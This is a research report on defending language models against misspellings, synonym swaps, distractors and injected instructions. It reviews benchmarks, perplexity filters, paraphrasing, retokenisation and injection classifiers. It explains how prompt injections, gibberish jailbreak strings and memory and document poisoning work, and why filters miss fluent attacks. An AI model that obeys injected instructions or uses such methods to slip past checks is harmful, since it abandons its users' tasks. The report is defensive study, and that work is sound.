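# Defences against word-level and distractor attacks on language models, and what attention can tell a defender

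## Word changes, distractors and injected instructions: what a defence has to stop

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. A program picks one piece, appends it and repeats the step. Such models are used to label reviews, answer questions about documents, translate and solve arithmetic problems. They can fail at all of these tasks after changes that a human reader would hardly notice, such as a misspelling or a synonym, or would skip, such as an irrelevant sentence. They can also abandon the task when a document contains an order to do something else. Researchers have proposed cleaning the text before it reaches the model, comparing the model's answers over several altered copies, and instructing or training the model to keep to its task. They have also proposed monitoring or changing the model's attention weights, which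 are numbers inside the network that govern how much each piece of text contributes to the next. How well these defences work depends on the kind of change a defender faces.

### Tokens, instruction and data

Before a language model's network processes text, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of character strings. A common word is usually one token. A misspelled word usually matches no entry, so the tokenizer splits it into several fragments, and the network receives a different sequence even if a human reader would correct the error without noticing. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an arithmetic problem that grew from 48 tokens to 63 after a few typos.

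The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. It can include questions, commands and background text, according to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025). To discuss these attacks, it helps to split the prompt into the instruction, which states the task, and the data, which is the text to perform it on. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of altered instructions, instead calls only the instruction the "prompt" and calls the data the "sample".

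The split between instruction and data matters because one instruction is often applied to thousands of items, so altering it can spoil every answer, while altering a single review spoils only one. It also matters because different people write the two parts. The instruction comes from the user or the application's developer, but the data may come from anyone who can post a review, publish a web page or send an email.

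### One prompt, altered in three ways

Suppose a model is given the instruction "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", followed by the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is good and I left happy". The right answer is "positive".

A word-level attack changes single words but keeps the meaning for a human reader. In an instruction to label a review "positive" or "negative", for example, it can misspell "negative" or replace "review" with "critique". The attack works if the model then labels a positive review "negative" or outputs something that isn't a label. A spelling checker can usually detect a misspelling, because the misspelled word is rarely in a dictionary, but it can't detect a substitution that leaves every word correctly spelled.

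A distractor is added text that is irrelevant to the task and contains no instructions. In a film review, it could be a remark about the number of seats in the cinema, which has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film and which a human reader would ignore. The attack succeeds if the model gives the review the wrong label.

An injected instruction is added text, usually inside the data, that tells the model to do a task other than the user's. For example, an attacker might end the review with an instruction to translate the text into French instead of rating it. Adding such an instruction is called prompt injection. If the model obeys, it does the attacker's task instead of the user's, but the French may be flawless, in which case a test that looks for confusion or bad grammar in the output will miss the attack.

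These definitions hold up well enough on the plain cases. Some others need a decision.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a prompt, and then the model's new answer is not an error. In one of the altered instructions in *PromptRobust*, "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" became "pause between" the two words, and the human judges rejected it. In another, a maths instruction asked for "the sum" to the problem instead of "the answer", so a model that adds up the numbers has followed the instruction it got. Changes to the data can have the same effect. If "good" becomes "dreadful" in a review, "negative" may be the right label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the information needed to reach it is still there. A defender can apply this criterion to a task without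 settling the harder question of whether two sentences are synonymous in general.

A random string of letters and digits counts as a distractor because it is irrelevant to the task and gives no instruction. The trigger in a backdoor attack can look identical, but that attack belongs to a different class because the manipulation happens during training. As Xu and Parhi describe it, someone plants examples in the training data so that a chosen string in a later prompt switches the model to a chosen behaviour.

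An unrelated puzzle in the middle of the review is harder to classify. This report distinguishes distractors from injected instructions by their text, so the puzzle is a distractor as long as no sentence tells the model to solve it. But the model may still solve it instead of rating the review, just as it would if told to. A researcher who classifies by the model's output may therefore call the same puzzle an injected instruction.

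Documents also contain harmless instructions, such as a recipe's step to preheat the oven or an email's request for a reply by Friday. A filter that deletes every imperative from the data would ruin such documents, and a user who wants a summary of the email wants the deadline in it. If the user tells the model to carry out the requests in the email, replying becomes part of the user's task. A defender therefore cannot separate injected instructions from innocent ones by grammar alone, and also needs to know what the user wanted.

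A defence against word changes, distractors and injected instructions has to protect the user's instruction. In jailbreaking, which Xu and Parhi list separately from prompt injection, the user is the adversary and wants output that the developer has trained the model to withhold, so the defender has to make the model resist the user's instruction.

### Attention, and why added text always takes some of it

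Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers that each contain many attention heads working in parallel. When a head computes the current token, it compares that token with itself and with each token before it, and gives each of them a raw score. The score for token *j*, written *s<sub>j</sub>*, comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, one that the network computes from the current token and one that it computes from token *j*. A high score means that, for this head, the two fit together. A function called the softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights:

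$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The head then multiplies a third list of numbers from each token by that token's weight, adds the results and outputs the total.

Suppose an attention head sees three tokens with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 raises the total to 18.50 and changes the weights to about 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The first token still has a score of 2 and still gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. It has lost more than a third of its weight only because the weights must add up to one.

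The added token gets some attention even if its score is low. With a score of −2, it would get a weight of about 0.01, and the first token's weight would barely change. But a hundred such tokens would together get about 55% of the attention, and the first token's weight would fall to 0.30. Since *e<sup>s</sup>* is positive for every finite score, any added text takes some attention from the existing text, whether or not an attacker wrote it. A fall in attention to the instruction therefore doesn't prove an attack, because a long, harmless document also causes one. A defender who monitors attention has to show that attacks cause a larger fall than length alone explains.

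Real models are more complicated than the example in two ways. From the second layer on, an added token also changes the lists of numbers from which the head computes its scores, so the existing tokens' scores change too. And a token with a large weight may still have little effect on the output, either because the list of numbers the head takes from it is near zero or because a later layer cancels its contribution. To measure a word's effect on the output, researchers compute attribution scores, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the model's error changes. The pictures of word importance in *PromptRobust* show attribution scores, although the paper calls them attention.

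### How researchers score attacks and defences

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly. It is the baseline for measuring an attack's effect. It also shows how much a defence harms normal performance, because a defence that garbles unaltered inputs lowers it.

The performance drop rate, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced to compare tasks with different scoring systems, is the fraction of its clean score that a model loses under attack:

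$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score}}$$

The drop rate is 0.33 both for a model that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and for one that falls from 0.30 to 0.20, so it does not show that the second model was hardly usable before the attack. A negative rate means the model did better under attack.

For injected instructions, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This is separate from performance on the user's task. If the model labels the review correctly and then also translates it as the attacker wanted, the attack succeeds even though the user's task is done correctly. Both the task and the attack fail if the model answers with gibberish.

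Some defences try to detect attacks rather than repair the input. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs flagged at that threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, which is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect detector. A detector with a high AUROC can still be unworkable if attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the false positive rate is 1%, 100,000 inputs will include 100 attacks and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even a detector that catches every attack would then be right in only about one alarm out of eleven.

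Every such figure also depends on what the attacker knew. In a static attack, the attacker chooses the text beforehand, without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the text to defeat the defence being tested. Success against static attacks shows little more than that a defence stops those particular texts.

Any defence that measures attention needs white-box access, which is the ability to read a model's weights and internal values as well as its output. Customers of commercial models usually lack this access, and researchers can lack it too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured attention in open models, but with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 they could only score the answers.

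### PromptRobust and its seven attacks

*PromptRobust* applied most of these ideas to models from 2023. Zhu, Wang and colleagues started with nine models, found that three could not do the tasks properly even with clean instructions, and attacked or tested the other six on 13 datasets, from sentiment classification and grammar to translation and mathematics. They produced 4,788 adversarial prompts, in each case altering the instruction and leaving the data unchanged. Four of the seven attacks used an automatic procedure that needed only the model's output. It tried changes to single words and kept those that most reduced the model's performance over a whole set of items, within limits on how far the wording could depart from the original.

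Two attacks, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, misspell words. TextFooler and BertAttack replace them with other words. The paper calls only substitution "word-level" and calls misspelling "character-level". CheckList appends a random string of ten characters, and StressTest appends a truism, in one variant five times. The seventh attack uses instructions written in another language and machine-translated into English. The table gives the paper's drop rates, first the average and then the rates for five of the six models.

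| Attack | Average | UL2 | ChatGPT | Llama2-13B | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 (ChatGPT's prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (misspelling) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| DeepWordBug (misspelling) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| TextFooler (substitution) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| BertAttack (substitution) | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
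| CheckList (random string) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| StressTest (truism) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Translation | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

On average, the models lose 0.31 and 0.33 of their score to substitution, and 0.12 and 0.11 to irrelevant additions. (The paper gives 39% for substitution in its introduction and 33% in its discussion of the results; the table's figures are safer to use.) Substitution also does more damage than irrelevant additions to UL2 and ChatGPT individually, so that ranking is probably sound. The averages are less reliable, because Vicuna and Llama 2 raise them, and both models did poorly on some of the tasks even without an attack. On a sentiment dataset with two possible labels, where random guessing would score about 50%, Vicuna averaged 21% with clean instructions, so it must often have produced no valid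 label.

Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with their originals and judged that at least 85% of them kept the same meaning. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues left out the kinds of prompt that the volunteers had rejected, the averages for substitution fell only to 0.29 and 0.31, while those for irrelevant additions rose to 0.16 and 0.13. But the volunteers were lenient, and accepted a maths instruction in which the word "question" had become "answer". In a further experiment, GPT-4 received altered instructions for classifying the sentiment of reviews that other researchers had already altered. Its accuracy under the two substitution attacks was 2% and 0%. Guessing at random would give about 50%, so scores near zero suggest that the new wording made the model reverse the labels or stop giving them, as one would expect if the substitutions had changed the meaning of the instruction.

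GPT-4's average drop rate was 0.08, against 0.18 for ChatGPT, but the way it was tested explains this more simply than robustness does. Searching for harmful changes takes many queries, which the researchers could not afford on GPT-4, so they gave it the prompts that had worked against ChatGPT. They warn that such prompts may transfer badly, and their own figures support this. T5-large, the smallest model in the set, lost 0.05 of its score to BertAttack prompts made for ChatGPT and 0.21 to those made for T5-large itself.

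The low figures for irrelevant additions also need a caveat, because random strings and truisms are about the crudest distractors there are and don't resemble the task. *PromptRobust* contains no injected instructions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues meant their altered prompts to imitate ordinary users' mistakes and explicitly distinguished them from prompt injection.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest three countermeasures but tested none of them as a defence. Developers could preprocess the input by detecting misspellings and irrelevant strings and tidying up the wording. They could include low-quality text in pre-training, so that the model has met such errors before. Or they could improve fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training. There is some indirect evidence for fine-tuning, since the chat version of Llama 2 held up better under attack than the version without that training.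 Instructions with three worked examples lost 0.21 on average, against 0.33 or 0.34 without examples.

### How newer models fare

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest later evidence on misspellings. Its program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. The researchers used it to test 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, adding errors only to the data. With errors in 10% of the words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% (the largest Gemma model) and 9.9% (the smallest Gemma model) of their score on clean data, averaged over tasks and languages. In the Qwen family, size made no consistent difference.

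Language and task mattered at least as much. Under misspelling, Gemma's score rose by 2% in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models barely got worse at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Multi-step arithmetic was more fragile, and at a rate of 70% their scores fell from around 40 points to around 27. Realistic errors also did less damage than random ones. At the same 70% rate, one Gemma model still solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems with keyboard-like errors, but only 12% with randomly chosen wrong letters. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen keyboard-like errors in their training text.

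Zhao and colleagues found that worked examples raised the scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled input, which seems to contradict *PromptRobust*. The likely reason is that *PromptRobust* corrupts the instruction, which examples can restate, while Zhao and colleagues corrupted the data, which examples cannot restate.

Typos also lower the accuracy of commercial models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 questions from four benchmarks in which one word in ten contained a wrong letter from a neighbouring key. Average accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.815. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 0.905 to 0.758. The difference between the two modes is worth following up but still tentative, because the comparison used only 100 questions per benchmark, and an accuracy near 0.8 on one benchmark therefore has a standard error of four percentage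 points.

Some of the character swaps in their arithmetic tests changed the problem itself. Swapping two digits in a numeral makes a different number, which gives the problem a different correct answer, so the change does not preserve meaning by the criterion of Romanou and colleagues. Among problems that the open models had solved in clean form, swapping neighbouring characters made 77% of the answers wrong when it hit a numeral and 33% when it did not. Part of the losses on arithmetic, including GPT-5.4's fall from 0.97 to 0.82 under character swaps, may therefore not be the model's failure. Zhao and colleagues excluded numbers from their typing errors for this sort of reason, so their smaller losses are the better guide.

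Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their word changes include misspellings, split and merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of small words such as articles. The worst of these changes lowered scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, compared with 7.1 to 9.4 for six open models of very different sizes. The commercial models show no clear advantage, although GPT-5 ran with its reasoning at the minimum setting. Taking the worst of several changes also makes any model look somewhat more fragile than it is, because some of the spread between changes is chance. Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, lowered scores less, by 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 for GPT-5.

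High accuracy on clean text does not predict a small loss when the text is altered. *PromptRobust* had found that model size does not predict it either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what the user of a dialogue system wants. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, but it lost nearly nine times as much to misspellings as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. The other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The test drew its misspellings only once, for 500 requests, so the exact ratio may not hold if the test is repeated.

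Comparing these losses with the *PromptRobust* table doesn't show that models have become more robust, because the 2023 attacks searched for the most damaging changes, while the later studies mostly add errors at random. A model that loses a tenth of its score to random errors will presumably lose more to chosen ones. The later tests also largely omit substitution, the most damaging attack of 2023. The closest they come is paraphrase by another language model, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7, but those tests didn't search for harmful wordings either.

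The number of distractors matters less than how closely they resemble the question. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models tested by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models had to follow four logical steps among irrelevant rules. Most stayed stable with 32 such rules in the prompt, and at least three (phi-4-reasoning-plus, qwen3.5-9b and gpt-oss:20b) still made no mistakes with 128, although one reasoning model, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, reasoning models became less accurate and spent more tokens on reasoning as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output in the same way. The extra reasoning apparently went into material that the models mistook for evidence, so a test that adds only random strings or stray remarks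 will make both the models and their defences look better than they are.

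## Cleaning or screening the input before the model reads it

A defender who can't change a language model can still use another program to clean the input by altering the text, or to screen it and hold back anything suspicious. Customers of commercial models can do both, because neither requires white-box access to the model that does the task. But the program can examine only the text, so it can detect misspellings much more easily than synonyms or irrelevant remarks, which look normal. Injected instructions are also hard to detect because they resemble the requests in ordinary email.

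### Correcting spelling and grammar

A spelling corrector looks up every word in a dictionary, collects near matches for those it can't find, and substitutes the most plausible one. In the usual formulation it picks the word *w* that maximises

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{typed string} \mid w)$$

The first factor is the probability of *w* in this sentence, and the second is the probability that someone who meant *w* would type this string. Grammar correctors use a trained model to rewrite whole sentences, so they can also catch errors that are real words, such as "form" for "from".

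When a spelling corrector changes "negatve" back to "negative", the network receives the tokens it would have received without the attack. But the results of Zhu, Wang and colleagues show that the benefit is limited. A perfect corrector could recover only the performance their models lost to misspelled instructions, about a fifth of the score on average, and none of the larger loss from substitution. The possible gain also depends on the task. The losses from the two misspelling attacks were 0.38 and 0.40 on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, but 0.09 and 0.05 on the reading test SQuAD V2.

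A developer who applies the same instruction to thousands of reviews can correct it once by hand. Automatic correction matters more for new text, such as users' questions and the data, but it helps newer models less because errors reduce their performance less. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, typing errors in one in ten words of the data lowered instruction-tuned models' scores by less than a tenth.

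But a corrector can also damage text that was already right. The rule above favours common words over rare ones, so it can change the surname "Smyth" to "Smith", and a model that then searches a customer database finds the wrong person. Correcting spelling can also break program code. The HTTP standard, for instance, has a header officially spelled "Referer", and a program that sends "Referrer" instead will not work as intended. Damage to dialect is harder to notice. In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually works, so a grammar corrector that changes it to "she is working" changes the meaning. A corrector also can't restore the swapped numerals that did so much harm in the arithmetic tests of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, because there is no dictionary to check numerals against.

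A developer can limit the damage from spelling correction by exempting code, capitalised words and quotations, but an attacker can also misspell words in those places. Correction also does not defend against distractors or injected instructions.

### The perplexity filter

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, perplexity is

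$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where the probability inside the sum is the one that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The filter rejects the text if its perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold.

A review of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a perplexity of 10. Appending ten tokens of gibberish with a probability of 0.0001 each raises it to 100. If the review has 200 tokens, the same gibberish raises the perplexity only to about 14, because the formula averages over the whole text. The windowed version of the filter avoids this dilution by cutting the text into short chunks and testing each one. A chunk containing only the ten gibberish tokens has a perplexity of 10,000, however long the review is.

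Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested whole-text and windowed perplexity filters on five chat models, against a jailbreak rather than word changes or distractors. In this attack, an automatic search finds a string of 20 tokens, usually gibberish, that stops a model from refusing a harmful request. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests without the string. The whole-text filter stopped every attack on four of the models and let through 1% on the fifth, while the windowed filter stopped every attack on all five.

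Both filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. If a rejected question counts as unanswered and the rejections fall at random, a false positive rate of 8.9% lowers a clean accuracy of 0.90 to 0.82. Jain and colleagues called such a loss untenable and suggested using the filter only to decide which prompts need further treatment.

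Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, examined the false positives more closely. They used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attacks of the same gibberish type, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these harmless prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics, foreign words or misspelled English.

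Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length to detect attacks. On test prompts not used in training, it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. Its F2 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms but gives more weight to missed attacks, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a simple perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

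Length helps the classifier because the attack appends a long string to a complete request, while harmless prompts with very high perplexity tend to be short. This pattern misleads the classifier on word-level attacks, because a one-sentence instruction with a misspelled word is also short with raised perplexity, and such texts were harmless in the training data.

### Why fluent text passes the filter

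Perplexity measures how unexpected the words are, which has little to do with whether they change the model's answer. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three sentences scored by GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, "This film is bad" about 237, and "This film is goodd" about 1,045. A filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 1,000 would block the typo, even though its meaning is clear, but allow "bad", which reverses the review.

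The windowed filter has trouble catching a synonym because one rare word raises a window's perplexity only slightly. Suppose all ten tokens in a window have a probability of 0.1, and an attacker replaces one with a rarer word whose probability is 0.02. The perplexity of the window rises from 10 to about 12. A threshold low enough to catch this change would also reject much ordinary prose. A grammatical distractor may not raise the perplexity at all, since each of its words follows naturally from the one before.

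Repetition can lower a prompt's perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks had a perplexity below 18, because after the first few marks the next one is easy to predict. For the same reason, the truism that *PromptRobust* repeats five times should pass a perplexity filter, though the filter would probably catch the random strings in the same benchmark.

The obvious response has been to lower the threshold. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this against attacks that plant text in the long-term memory of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. It applied GPT-2 filters with thresholds between 75 and 200 to every entry before the agent stored it. Strict thresholds suppressed some cruder attacks, but they worked less well against natural-looking entries unless the agent also became noticeably less useful. For comparison, a filter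 set at either 75 or 100 would reject the sentence "This film is good".

Alterations to searchable documents are no easier to find. *"Someone Hid It"* (2026) compared the perplexity of documents altered by its attack with that of the original collections, which held about 50,000 documents each. The alterations raised every document's perplexity, but none scored above the highest-scoring original, and most scored below the hundredth highest. A defender who deleted the hundred documents with the highest perplexity from such a collection would lose genuine material and still miss most of the attacks.

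Neither study tests single-word changes to an instruction, but both are relevant because they involve text that stays within the normal range. A defender also can't reuse a perplexity threshold from someone else's experiment without recalibrating it, because perplexity values from different language models are not comparable (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024).

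*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* checks tokens one at a time instead of in windows, using their neighbours as context. This should locate a gibberish string more precisely. It doesn't help with a synonym that is only slightly less expected than the original word, since many unaltered words in any text are just as unexpected.

### Paraphrase by a second model

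A defender can have a second language model reword all of the input instead of rejecting odd text. The defender hopes that rewording will keep the meaning but remove the attacker's exact wording. Jain and colleagues tested this against the same gibberish strings, using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as the paraphraser with a limit of 100 tokens. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the target models complied with.

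| Target model | Request without string | Request with string | Request with string, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the string, so there was little effect to remove. Its compliance dropped slightly because the paraphraser sometimes refused to reword a harmful request.

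Paraphrasing the prompts lowered answer quality on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, partly because the paraphraser occasionally answered the prompt instead of rewording it. The target model then received an answer rather than a question, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Better paraphrasers would presumably make this mistake less often, but rewording can still make newer models less accurate, as Romanou and colleagues found with GPT-5.

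A paraphraser that answers a question instead of rewording it may also carry out an injected instruction, so this error matters more for injected instructions than for jailbreaks. Even a faithful paraphrase leaves the injection in place, because a reworded "translate this review into French" is still an instruction to translate. Distractors survive for the same reason, unless the paraphraser happens to drop them.

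Paraphrasing is better suited to word-level attacks. A capable paraphraser will usually correct a misspelled word and may replace a strange synonym with a common one. But the target model may handle the new wording even worse than the attacker's. A defender can reduce that risk by comparing the model's answers across several paraphrases, which is a form of voting.

### Retokenisation

Retokenisation changes how the tokenizer splits the text without changing any characters. The token "studying" can become "study" and "ing". Many tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones in a fixed order, and Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges. They expected the gibberish strings to depend on particular combinations of tokens, which the new splits would break up.

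Skipping 40% of merges lowered attack success from 0.79 to 0.52 on Vicuna and from 0.95 to 0.52 on Guanaco, but on Falcon attack success rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the models won fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Retokenisation was a weaker defence than paraphrasing. It also made Vicuna comply with 11% of harmful requests that had no attack string, up from 6%. Jain and colleagues suspect that training to refuse doesn't carry over well to text split into tokens in unusual ways.

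More recent work explains why retokenization can't do much against attacks in ordinary language. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave models the same prompts in many different segmentations to study how models process text, not to test a defence. The models usually still did the right task. In the open model OLMo-2-7B, the internal differences between normal and altered segmentations shrank during training, except in the last layer, and so did the differences caused by typos. Unusual segmentations could still lower performance on easy problems.

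Retokenisation is practical because a model can still understand a word split into pieces, such as "study" plus "ing". For the same reason, it doesn't stop injected instructions, distractors or synonym substitutions, which the model also understands when split. It doesn't help with misspelled words either, because the tokenizer has already broken them into fragments, and a different set of fragments doesn't restore the intended word.

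### System 2 Attention: keeping only the relevant text

The softmax gives some weight to every token in the prompt, so the only sure way to stop a distractor from taking attention is to remove it beforehand. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) proposed having a language model do this, in *System 2 Attention*. The name alludes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. The method has two steps:

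1. The model receives the whole prompt with a request to rewrite it so that only the material relevant to the question remains.
2. The model receives the rewritten text in place of the original and answers the question.

Despite its name, System 2 Attention only rewrites text. Unlike methods that use attention weights to choose what to delete, it neither reads nor changes those weights. It therefore works with models that customers can access only by sending text.

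Weston and Sukhbaatar tested the idea on Llama-2-70B-chat. They used factual questions that included the user's opinion about the answer, maths problems with an irrelevant sentence, and requests for arguments on topics where the user had stated a view. With the rewritten prompts, the model gave more correct answers and wrote arguments that followed the user's view less closely. This is the only method in this section designed specifically for distractors.

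Rewriting the input is weakest at the first step, because the model has to read the distractor to remove it. A remark about cinema seats is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but a distractor that closely resembles the question is harder to recognise, and *Lost in the Noise* found that this is the kind that misleads reasoning models. An injected instruction could also take over the rewriting step, which Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiments did not test for.

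The rewrite can also lose facts needed for the answer. If a question depends on four facts and the rewrite keeps each with a probability of 0.98, all four survive in about 92% of cases. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 on clean text that never answers correctly with a fact missing would then have an accuracy of about 0.83, even if the rewrite removed every distractor. The same model would do better without the rewrite if the distractors lowered its accuracy only to 0.85. Several models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* stayed stable among 32 irrelevant rules, and for them the rewrite would add risk without benefit. Rewriting makes more sense for weaker models or for long documents with little relevant text.

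### Classifiers that flag injected instructions

A text classifier for prompt injection is usually a small language model trained on examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". Software blocks the texts it flags. Because the training examples contain attackers' orders and tricks, the classifier can catch fluent injected instructions that perplexity filters would miss. It is unlikely to flag a synonym or a distractor, because neither contains a command.

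Published scores for such detectors are often close to perfect. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows that much of this comes from how researchers test them. He gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers to separate attacks from harmless prompts. His main classifier used activations, the numbers Llama-3.1-8B computes internally while processing a prompt, rather than the text itself, so it needs white-box access.

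The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test, where the training and test portions both contain prompts from every dataset. When Fomin removed one whole dataset at a time from training and tested on that dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The likely reason is that a dataset's style reveals whether its prompts are attacks. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises the layout of a particular email collection can label everything in it harmless without assessing what the emails ask for. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. This can only be part of the explanation, because sizeable losses also appeared on datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies for such shortcuts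 made little difference, changing accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

A particular user's results can also differ from the pooled figure. The classifier flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. A firm that installs such a detector is in the second situation, because the detector was not trained on the firm's emails.

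Fomin also ran ready-made text classifiers on his collection. On instructions hidden in emails and other outside data, their results differed wildly:

- Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected 37.3% and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts.
- ProtectAI's detector caught 8.0% and flagged 4.2%.
- A detector from the company Deepset caught over 99.9% but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

The activation classifier detected 66.7% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 6.8%. Among the text classifiers, PromptGuard 2 has by far the most usable balance between detection and false alarms, but if one input in a thousand is an attack, it would raise about 37 true alarms and 400 false ones per 100,000 inputs.

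Fomin tested a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the judge by asking it, in four different wordings, whether a prompt was an attack. Detection of injected instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, and the wording that reached 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

### When the blocked instruction was a helpful one

Fomin's harmless prompts show how often a classifier raises a false alarm, but not how the alarm affects someone trying to get a task done. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured that effect for agents. Their benchmark combines 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life with injected instructions to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it meets along the way, such as a notice to confirm a payment with a code sent by email. A detector that treats all instructions in outside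 data as attacks will therefore fail.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent. All the attacks used one fixed template, which presents the attacker's order as an important message.

| Detector | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
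| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

With ProtectAI's detector, the agent completed almost none of its tasks, which helps explain why so few attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 had little effect on harmless runs (the difference between 53.3% and 60.0% is four tasks out of 60). Under attack, it lowered the attack success rate by about 11 points and the share of completed tasks by about 35. Task completion fell because the software discards the entire tool output when it finds an injected instruction, including information the agent needs. Removing only the injected passage would preserve that information. Li and colleagues describe PromptArmor, which does this with a language model as the judge, but they did not test it.

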